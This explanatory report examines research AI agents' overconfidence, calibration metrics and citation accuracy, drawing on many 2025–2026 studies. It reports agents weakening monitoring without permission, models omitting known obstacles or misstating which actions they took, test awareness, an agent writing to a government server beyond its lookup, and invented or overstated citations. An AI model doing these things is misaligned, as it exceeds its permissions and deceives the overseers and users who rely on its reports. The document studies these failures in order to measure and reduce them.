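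Even a low rate of overstepping can matter to a busy service. Anthropic repeats its test tasks hundreds to thousands of times, partly to catch rare behavior. If an agent oversteps in an average of one in 1,000 tasks, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one lapse in 1,000 tasks is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A library that handles 20 requests a day would reach 1,000 in 50 days, while a trial of 30 requests would most likely find no lapses.

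The harm also depends on what the agent can change. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines 177,436 publicly available tools dating from November 2024 to February 2026. All were built on MCP, the connection standard that many library products now use. The paper sorts them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or computer.

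Stein measured use by downloads, which were available for 42,498 of the tools, and could not observe whether agents called the tools after download. Software-related tools made up 90% of the downloads. The 65% is therefore good evidence of a shift towards agents that act, but it does not measure the share of library or newsroom agents that can change records.

Nor do the recent cases fit a neat division between reading and acting. The Medicare agent was looking something up when it wrote a file to a government server. With a browser, an agent can read a page and also submit the form on it, so an operator who counts only tools named "send" or "delete" will underestimate what the agent can do. (Whether permission prompts and access limits would help is a separate question.)

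Research on coding agents offers a better way to measure the problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 transcripts from a public dataset and from its researchers' own coding agents. In the public dataset, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. That figure can't be applied to reference work, but a library could use the same method. It could randomly sample its agent's transcripts, including those nobody complained about, and record how many tasks gave the agent a chance to exceed its limits and how often it did.

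## Why are agents surer of their work than they should be?

Agents are overconfident partly because most tests of language models reward a guess over an admission of doubt. Search tools add to the problem because they rarely signal that an answer is wrong. An agent that reviews finished work also tends to look for reasons to approve it. The argument about test scoring rests mainly on mathematics, while the evidence on search and self-review comes from small models and coding tasks. Training for calibration and asking for a more critical review reduce overconfidence but don't eliminate it.

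### Measuring the gap

Suppose a library agent matches ten incomplete references to catalogue records, giving five matches 90% confidence and the other five 30%. A librarian then checks all ten.

| Stated confidence | Result | Matches | Squared error of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Right | 3 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 90% | Wrong | 2 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 | 1.62 |
| 30% | Right | 2 | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 | 0.98 |
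| 30% | Wrong | 3 | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 | 0.27 |
| All | | 10 | | 2.90 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence, measures the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps according to the size of the groups:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

In the 90% group, 60% of the matches are right, a gap of 0.3. In the 30% group, 40% are right, a gap of 0.1. The ECE is therefore 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2. The agent's average confidence (60%) differs from its overall accuracy (50%) by only 0.1, because its underconfidence in the 30% group offsets some of its overconfidence in the 90% group.

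The Brier score skips the grouping and averages the squared errors, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = Σ (confidence − result)² ÷ number of answers

Here the Brier score is 2.90 ÷ 10 = 0.29. Zero is the best possible result on both measures. The Brier score penalizes confident errors heavily, so the two wrong matches made with 90% confidence account for more than half of the 2.90 total.

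A good ECE doesn't guarantee useful confidence scores. An agent that gave all ten matches 50% confidence would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25, better than the agent in the table on both counts, but the librarian couldn't tell from its scores which matches to check. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The agent in the table has an AUROC of 0.6, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

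### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident falsehoods to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out if it hasn't seen them often enough. The researchers prove that a model that fits its training text well will still make errors, even if every statement in that text is true. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once in the text, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

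A language model is often well calibrated after pretraining. At that stage, GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but the match was worse after post-training.

In the second stage, developers adjust the model to give better answers and measure progress with benchmarks. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Even a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365. As a result, a model that always guesses will outrank an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know".

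They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 75% it breaks even, and at 60% it can expect to lose 0.6 points, so it should abstain. (The paper lists the penalty for this threshold as 2, apparently by mistake, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

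Under ordinary grading, the agent scores 5 points for submitting all ten catalogue matches and only 3 for submitting just those it was 90% confident in. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong match, submitting all ten scores 5 − 15 = −10. But an agent that follows the rule and submits only its 90% matches still scores 3 − 6 = −3, because only 60% of them are right. The penalty gives a developer a reason to fix the agent's overconfidence, but the agent still has to learn when it is likely to be wrong.

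### Are test scores really to blame?

The arithmetic is sound, but benchmark scores may not be the main reason models bluff. Many developers train models on human ratings, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), they also prefer responses that agree with them. A model could learn to bluff from these preferences even if every benchmark changed its scoring. Kalai and colleagues support their explanation with proofs and a survey of benchmarks, which cannot show how much each incentive contributes.

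Another objection is that no scoring rule could eliminate false answers. *The System Hallucination Scale* describes a 2024 proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a simple system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. Both claims can be true if the proof counts "I don't know" as a failure to give the right answer. The reply matters more than the proof for a library or clinic, because these services can tell a reader that they don't have an answer.

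The argument also fits single questions better than an agent's usual work. Kalai and colleagues count a long response as an error if it contains any falsehood, and they acknowledge that this ignores the number and severity of the errors. Besides answering or abstaining, a research agent writing a report can hedge a doubtful claim, leave it out or ask the user a question. But being able to search does not remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards an answer when the search finds nothing conclusive.

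Some newer benchmarks penalize errors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal test, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, whose main measure gives zero to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation. This discourages an agent from adding a doubtful citation that the assignment doesn't need, because it could lose credit for everything else. The incentive is weaker when the assignment requires the citation. The work must meet every requirement to pass, so an agent that left the citation out would presumably fail too, and would lose nothing by guessing.

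### Before, during and after a task

An agent's confidence has to account for a series of actions, any of which may fail. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested whether agents could predict the outcome of 100 software repairs from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks require changes to an average of 107 lines across about four files. Three models attempted the repairs. For each attempt, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read the files but couldn't run the tests.

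The researchers asked for estimates before the work began, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished repair. In another version of the final review, they told the agent to look for faults before estimating. The table shows how far the average estimate exceeded the actual success rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Repairs that worked | Before | Three-quarters through | After | After looking for faults |
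|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | +35 | +12 | +39 | +26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +77 | +45 | +55 | +40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +37 | −10 | +34 | +20 |

Gemini's estimates of the chance of success averaged 77% after it read the finished repairs, but only 22% of the repairs worked. Its estimates before it began averaged 99%, so they could differ little between easy and hard tasks.

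The estimates improve much less during the work than they appear to. GPT and Claude grew more doubtful as a run went on, but by similar amounts whether the repair later succeeded or failed. Claude even lost slightly more confidence in its successful runs. An operator who used this doubt to decide which runs to stop would stop many that would have succeeded. Gemini was a partial exception, because its AUROC rose from 0.49 a quarter of the way through to 0.64 at the halfway point.

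Agents tended to distinguish successes from failures slightly better before the work, when they knew less, than after it. Claude's AUROC was 0.64 before and 0.55 after. The difference was in the same direction for all three models but not statistically significant for any. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible repair reassures the reviewer. In one task, an agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the repair depended on a setting whose exact name it didn't know. After seeing a reasonable-looking repair, an agent gave it an 82% chance, but the repair failed.

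Looking for faults helped because it made the reviewer check what an ordinary reviewer took for granted. One repair that failed was meant to add a missing field to a library catalogue's search results. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of working. The fault-finding reviewer followed the data further, found that later code would still drop the field, and gave it 25%.

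The improvement had different causes in different models. Claude and Gemini lowered their estimates more for failed repairs than for successful ones, which suggests that they were finding real faults, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. GPT lowered its estimates by about 11 points for successes and 12 for failures, so it became more cautious without becoming better at spotting failures. A simple statistical correction of GPT's ordinary estimates would have given an expected calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the fault-finding review. The fault-finding review also cost more, at $0.52 per task compared with $0.23.

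A second opinion from another model may offer less protection than it seems to. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether a repair would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. When asked to look for faults, the models agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of the shared predictions were right. If three agents all tend to approve everything, their approval of a reading list is weak evidence that the list is sound.

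Nobody has repeated this experiment with research tasks, and newer models may do better. The result still suggests an easy change in how a library words its requests. A librarian could ask an agent to find an item on a reading list that breaks one of the lecturer's conditions, instead of asking whether the list meets them. The agent would then have a reason to open the twelve links and might notice the preprints.

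### Why search makes an agent surer

Unlike a programmer's agent, a research agent relies mainly on search, and this seems to affect its confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. One answered from memory, one was told to use a tool, and one was trained to use it. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a program that runs code for mathematics problems. The table shows the model's average confidence on questions that all three versions got wrong.

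| Questions | Tool | From memory | Instructed to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. But search also made the model more accurate. On Natural Questions, its accuracy rose from 15.5% when it answered from memory to 43.1% after it was trained to search. A reader would get the right answer far more often, but would have even less warning when the answer was wrong.

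Xuan and colleagues think the difference comes from the feedback agents get. Faulty code often produces an error message, while a search engine almost always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. The results may share words with the question, and an agent can mistake that overlap for support. The agent may also treat searching as a sign that it has researched the question properly. The experiment didn't test these explanations directly, but they fit Sethi and colleagues' finding that when tools failed, models invented answers after a misleading success message but never after an explicit error.

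The contrast between the tools is less certain than the table suggests. Each tool was used on a different kind of question, so some of the difference may come from the subject matter. The paper describes the search tool as web search, but the trained model searched a stored copy of Wikipedia from 2018. All the confidence figures are also very high, including those for answers from memory and with the code tool. Running code reduced the model's overconfidence, but the model was still about 87% to 89% sure of its wrong answers.

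Training the model to search raised its confidence in wrong answers, which is consistent with the argument that rewards for right answers encourage bluffing. Training it to use code had the opposite effect, which that argument does not explain. Overconfidence therefore seems to depend on the kind of feedback an agent gets while it works, as well as on how developers score it.

### Rewarding honest confidence

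Xuan and colleagues also trained search agents to state their confidence and rewarded them for stating it accurately. One version of the reward started with a point for a right answer and subtracted the squared error from the Brier score:

reward = result − (confidence − result)²

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This formula has a loophole, because an agent that reports 0% confidence gains no more from a right answer than from a wrong one. The wrong answer earns 0 − 0 = 0, and the right answer earns 1 − 1 = 0.

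The agents' results suggest that the loophole mattered. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of factual questions the agents had not trained on, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) reached an excellent ECE of 0.05, meaning that its confidence closely matched how often it was right. But its accuracy was 24.4%, compared with 40.7% under ordinary training.

The researchers closed the loophole by giving every right answer at least one point and every wrong answer zero or less. Greater confidence raised the score for a right answer and lowered it for a wrong one. With this reward, the same model's ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.15 and its accuracy stayed at about 41%. Two other small models also became much better calibrated on these questions without losing more than half a percentage point of accuracy. The improvement in calibration carried over when the agents used a live web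 search service.

This is better evidence for changing incentives than the benchmark survey, because the researchers changed the reward and measured the effect. But the models had 3 to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, and answered short questions with a single correct answer. A literature review has no single correct answer to reward, and a trainer would have to decide which of its claims the model's confidence refers to.

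### Signs of doubt in the whole run

An operator who cannot retrain a model may still be able to estimate its confidence from the trajectory. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, use the probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens it writes. The probability is high when one continuation is much more likely than the others, and low when several are about equally likely. Existing methods often look only at the last step, where an agent may describe a mistaken result in very confident prose.

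Their method turns each run into 48 numbers, which describe how the probabilities change from step to step, how much they vary within a step, how the run starts and ends, and how long it is. A simple statistical formula weighs these numbers to produce a confidence score between 0 and 1. The researchers fit the weights using past runs that an AI judge had marked as right or wrong. They chose a simple formula because marked runs are expensive to collect, and more complex methods gave less stable results with only 100 to 400 marked runs.

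The method was better calibrated than the confidence agents stated in words. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, its ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.45 for stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, an even harder set, the figures were 0.03 and 0.66.

The second result is less impressive than it looks, because the method was hardly better at telling which answers were right. AUROC on Humanity's Last Exam rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. Models get most of that exam wrong, so a method can achieve a very low ECE by giving nearly every answer a low score, much like the agent that gave all ten catalogue matches 50%. The gain on GPQA is more useful, because AUROC there rose from 0.59 to 0.71.

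A library could use such a score to send the least certain answers to a librarian. It would need a few hundred marked runs and a model whose supplier reveals token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues report that weights learned on one kind of task can work on another, which would reduce the marking, but the library would still have to check that they work on its own questions.

### Unfinished work that sounds finished

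Most users see only a message that the work is done, not a confidence score, and an agent can mislead them without writing anything false. If it reports that it has summarised the files in a folder but doesn't mention that it couldn't open one of them, the user will assume that the summary covers them all.

Current models still do this. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card for the two models, which the company released in November 2026. Both performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". "Known" means that the models had met the obstacles and left them out of their reports. A model that never noticed that a file had failed to open would have a different problem, and would need better checks on its tools.

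OpenAI had already cancelled the release of an earlier model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly for a similar reason. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less reliable at explaining what it had done during a task. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes did not accurately disclose which actions it had or hadn't performed. It had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task, but neither article shows that one change caused the other.

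Clearer instructions might reduce such omissions. OpenAI's advice to developers, summarised in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, includes prompts that tell the model to state its assumptions and to stop and ask when something blocks it. A library could also require every report to end with a list of the searches that failed and the files the agent could not open. This requirement resembles the single sentence that nearly eliminated dishonest answers in Sethi and colleagues' experiment, but nobody has tested it on long research reports.

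Test results may also make current models look more candid than they are in ordinary use. According to the system card quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. A model that recognises a test of its honesty might report obstacles that it would leave out in ordinary use. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

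Outsiders have little information for comparing the calibration of the newest models. OpenAI ran an internal hallucination test on GPT-6 Astra, but the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of questions. Other published figures don't measure calibration. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and business analysis correctly on all five attempts. It got at least one attempt wrong on the other 37.5%, but the figure doesn't show whether the model gave any warning when it was wrong.

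An information service can measure an agent's overconfidence by having it state its confidence in each answer and checking a random sample. The sample has to be fairly large. If an agent gives ten answers at 90% confidence and eight are right, the result is weak evidence of overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated agent would do that badly or worse about a quarter of the time. If it gives 100 such answers and only 75 are right, bad luck is very unlikely to be the reason. For agents that don't state a confidence level, staff could instead count how many of the tasks the agent reported as complete were actually finished.

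## Do the sources that research agents cite support what they say?

Cited sources often don't support the claims attached to them. In tests published in May 2026, leading commercial models almost always linked to a working page on the right subject, but the page supported the specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time. Invented and dead links are less common, and software can remove most of them. Newer models still draw conclusions that go beyond their sources. It is hard to tell how much they have improved, because tests of these models measure different things.

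### Four ways a citation can fail

Suppose a housing advice agent tells a tenant, "You have 21 days to appeal", and links to a council web page. The link can fail in four ways.

| Fault | What the tenant finds |
|---|---|
| The source does not exist | An error page, because the agent made up the address |
| The link is dead | An error page, because the council has removed the real page |
| The page is off the subject | A guide to appealing against parking fines |
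| The page does not support the claim | A guide to housing appeals that gives a different deadline |

The tenant can't tell an invented address from a dead one, but either way they know something is wrong. The last fault is the easiest to miss, because the page looks right until someone reads the relevant paragraph.

A claim can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it. For example, a report might correctly give a deadline as 21 days but cite a page that doesn't say so. *CompareDR* (2026), a test of research reports, therefore asks its AI judge for separate verdicts on whether the cited source supports the claim and whether the claim is true. The judge may not use other sources to reach the first verdict.

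A good citation doesn't prove that the agent got the claim from that source either. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model's decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. An agent could answer from memory and then look for a page that seems to match. (Which part of a research system introduces such faults is a separate question, which *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) investigates.)

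### Citation precision and recall

Citation precision, also called citation accuracy, is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of sentences that are fully supported by their citations, out of all the sentences that need support. Suppose the agent gives the tenant a five-sentence answer:

| Sentence | Citations | Citations that support it | Fully supported? |
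|---|---|---|---|
| You can appeal against this decision. | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| You have 21 days. | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| The appeal is free. | 1 | 0 | No |
| You can stay in your home while you wait. | 0 | 0 | No |
| The advice centre can help with the form. | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 3 of 5 |

Precision is 3 ÷ 6 = 50%, and recall is 3 ÷ 5 = 60%. If the agent deleted its three bad citations, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 60%. The tenant would still read that the appeal is free, with no source to support it. A supplier that advertises only high precision may therefore have an agent that cites very little.

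### An audit from August 2025

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine public systems, including five deep research modes, on 303 questions. Of these, 168 came from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public debates, and 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. The results date from 27 August 2025, so the products tested are now more than a year old.

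The researchers split each answer into statements and downloaded the full text of the sources it listed. An AI judge then decided whether each source supported each statement, making about 80,000 decisions in all. The researchers compared these decisions with the citations in the answer to determine which citations were accurate. On a sample of 100, the judge's decisions agreed only moderately with those of human annotators (a correlation of 0.62).

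| System | Citation accuracy | Statements no listed source supports | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79% | 13% | 55% | 15% |
| YouChat deep research | 72% | 75% | 63% | 20% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62% | 90% | 95% | 0% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58% | 98% | 63% | 6% |
| Gemini deep research | 50% | 54% | 80% | 11% |
| GPT-5 with ordinary web search | 31% | 59% | 70% | 16% |

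Citation accuracy ranged from 50% to 79% across the deep research modes. (The paper's text gives 40% for Gemini, but its table gives 50%.) GPT-5's citations were much more accurate in its deep research mode than with ordinary web search.

The figures for unsupported statements are less reliable. Perplexity's average answer contained about six citations, and at 58% accuracy, three or four of them should have supported a statement. But if 98% of statements were unsupported, the average answer had less than one supported statement. The judge may have excluded some well-cited statements from this measure by classing them as filler, but the gap is large enough to make the 98% figure doubtful.

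The last two columns cover only the debate questions. An answer counts as one-sided if it doesn't include points both for and against the view in the question. This standard is harsh when someone asks for only one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The researchers worry that users may get back whichever view they started with. GPT-5's deep research mode produced arguments for a ban on bottled water when asked why we should ban it, and arguments against a ban when asked why we should not.

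DeepTRACE counts an answer as overconfident if it is one-sided and the judge gives its tone the highest of five confidence ratings. This measure doesn't compare confidence with accuracy, so it can't show whether a system is well calibrated. Copilot scored 0% because none of its one-sided answers received the highest rating.

### Working links, weaker support

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents with web search, using 130 questions from two existing benchmarks. For each citation, software checked whether the link opened. An AI judge then decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it.

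| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

A reader who checks whether a few links look sensible would be reassured by every model in this table. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both gave less factual support than the versions before them. Three open models did much worse at the basic task of producing a report with valid citations, and managed it for only 17% to 40% of questions.

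The scoring rules probably make support look somewhat weaker than it is. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, though it may have been intended only for the last one. The judge also counted uncertain cases as unsupported.

### Newer models

A report can overstate its conclusion even when its individual citations are good. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this "smoothing" in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. In their example, a report concluded that one way of generating images looked more promising than another and cited a paper on the first method. That paper reported that the method won in human ratings, but one of its tables showed the method losing on another test.

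To measure smoothing, the researchers extracted each report's main conclusions. One AI agent searched all the cited documents for evidence that supported each conclusion, and another searched them for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers consider a conclusion materially misleading if it scores 3 or more. The table shows the share of conclusions that reached this level, as a range across four sets of questions.

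| System | Materially smoothed conclusions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

These October 2026 results are the most direct evidence here about how recent research agents use their sources. They aren't comparable to the 39% to 77% in *Cited but Not Verified*, because they concern a report's main conclusions, which are harder to get right than single facts. They show that overconfidence persists even when a report's sources are real and relevant.

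*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) tested 14 models, including recent ones, on clinical questions. The models were told to back every claim with an exact quote from medical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 supplied exact quotes for 98% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37% of them. For the older GPT-5.4, the quotes fully supported 76%.

The guidelines supported most of Claude's unsupported claims, but Claude had quoted too little to prove them. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, the share of fully supported claims rose from 37% to 85%. The models all received the same preselected guideline sections, so the test measures how well they cite, not how well an agent searches.

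### Why more searching can hurt

Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls and found that agents cited less accurately after more research. The table shows the share of claims that the cited page supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The agents kept finding suitable pages. At every level, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were relevant. The researchers suggest that the agents were overloaded with information. An agent that has read a hundred pages has to keep track of which page each fact came from, and may combine facts from two pages but cite only one.

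Long runs also give an agent more chances to take shortcuts. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) identifies several from records of agents' runs. Some agents relied on the short extracts in search results without opening the pages. Others filled gaps from memory when the report's structure called for information they hadn't found. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. They think citing unopened pages contributes to smoothing, but Luna had one of the lowest smoothing rates in their test, so it can't explain most of the differences between systems.

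More searching may also change the claims a report makes. A report based on 150 searches can include many precise figures, which are harder to support than the few simple statements that a report based on two searches is likely to make. The experiment did not hold the claims constant, so it can't separate this effect from overload. Singha Roy and colleagues' results also suggest that the amount of material is not the only cause. Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more, but within any one system the number of documents made almost no difference.

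A promising approach would be to let the agent search widely, then have it reopen each cited page and compare it with the sentence that cites it. Limiting the agent to two searches would be a poorer remedy, because a well-cited report can still leave out most of what matters. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scored reports from 16 agents on how broadly and deeply they covered a subject, and the best agent, Claude Opus 5, scored 57%.

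### Invented references

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) separated invented links from dead ones. They tried each link and searched the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, for the ones that failed. They counted a failed link as dead if the archive had a copy of the page and as invented if it didn't. This method can wrongly count a real page as invented if the archive never saved it.

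Their April 2026 paper covers ten older systems, all answering questions from the same benchmark. Between 5% and 18% of links did not work, and 3% to 13% appeared to be invented.

| System | Links that did not work | Links apparently invented |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% |
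| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% |

Together, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler search systems, but the higher figure mostly reflects Gemini, which gave about 113 links per question and supplied almost three-quarters of the deep research links. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than most of the simpler systems did. Most of its failed links were to real pages that had since disappeared, which suggests it found them through a search. None of GPT-4o's failed links had an archived copy, so it may have written the addresses from memory.

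In a separate test of three models, the share of links that failed ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. In healthcare, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed, compared with 5.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. These figures include dead links as well as invented ones. The researchers took the links from the output of the models' search tools rather than from their finished answers, so some may never have reached a reader.

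### Can software check the citations?

Software is good at finding links that don't work. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool and let them replace broken links before finalizing their answers to 435 questions. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visits, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher. The researchers used a real browser to open a sample of unclassified links from an earlier test, and 11% were dead. At that rate, the unclassified links would add about one or two percentage points.

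The tool's effectiveness also depends on whether the model acts on its warnings. The much smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, sometimes for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links were still bad.

A link checker doesn't test whether a page supports a claim, and a model might replace a dead link with a working page that is no better as evidence. Another model can check for support, but it sometimes accepts unsupported claims and rejects supported ones. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), systems had to say how closely existing papers matched a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims that a paper was a near match. When the systems checked their own claims, they caught 21 of the 26 wrong ones but rejected 3 of the 12 correct ones.

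This result is better than Kaddour and colleagues' tests of self-review would suggest, perhaps because checking whether one paper matches one question is a much narrower task than checking whether a whole repair works. The sample is small, though. A library could use this kind of check to decide which citations staff should read first, but not to delete citations automatically.

### Why benchmarks disagree

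*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity, has 100 tasks based on real requests to Perplexity's research product. Experts helped write about 39 criteria for each task, about five of which concern citations, such as whether the report cites the right primary documents. Each criterion has a weight, and serious faults subtract points. Scores for citation quality ranged from 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search to 64.6% for Perplexity's own system running on Claude Opus 4.6.

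Perplexity built the test and came first in it, which is a reason for caution. However, its researchers also put the company at a disadvantage by sending back for revision any task on which Perplexity's system scored above 90%.

A score of 64.6% on DRACO is a share of weighted points, not the share of citations that were accurate. Studies that count support directly may count individual statements or whole answers. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites a 2025 medical study in which about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements were unsupported, even with web search. If each statement in a five-statement answer independently has a 70% chance of being supported, all five will be supported only 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The same model could then be reported as having 70% of its statements supported or 83% of its answers not fully supported.

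The choice of judge can change a score just as much. In DRACO, three AI models graded the same reports, and the leading system scored 50.4% overall with GPT-5.2, 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The top four systems stayed in the same order, but Claude Opus 4.5 ranked below OpenAI's o3 system with Gemini as the judge and above it with the other two. The Claude judge gave Claude Opus 4.5 a score 12 points higher than the Gemini judge did, but gave Gemini Deep Research a score only about 2 points higher, so it may favour models from its own family. *DREAM* (2026) also found that rankings were more stable than scores when the judge changed.

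Studies also differ in how they treat missing evidence. DeepTRACE left out pages that its software could not open, about 15% of the total, so a system with many dead links could still score well on citation accuracy. In DREAM, two open-source agents received citation scores of about 5 and 1 out of 100, mainly because they rarely linked their claims to any source. A test that measured only citation precision would have ignored most of those claims.

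Estimates of citation accuracy differ even between studies that share some questions. According to Rao and colleagues, DeepResearch Bench reported citation accuracy of 78% to 94%. *Cited but Not Verified* took some of its questions from that benchmark, but used later models and its own judge, and found support of 39% to 77% among leading models.

Products also change under the same name. DeepTRACE tested Gemini's deep research mode in August 2025, and DRACO tested a version from that December. Their citation figures, 50% and 51.5%, don't show that the product stayed the same, because one is a share of citations and the other a share of points. A library choosing between two agents would learn more by giving both the same questions in the same week. Staff could then check a random sample of statements, including those without citations, against the cited pages.

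## How does one early mistake reach the final answer?

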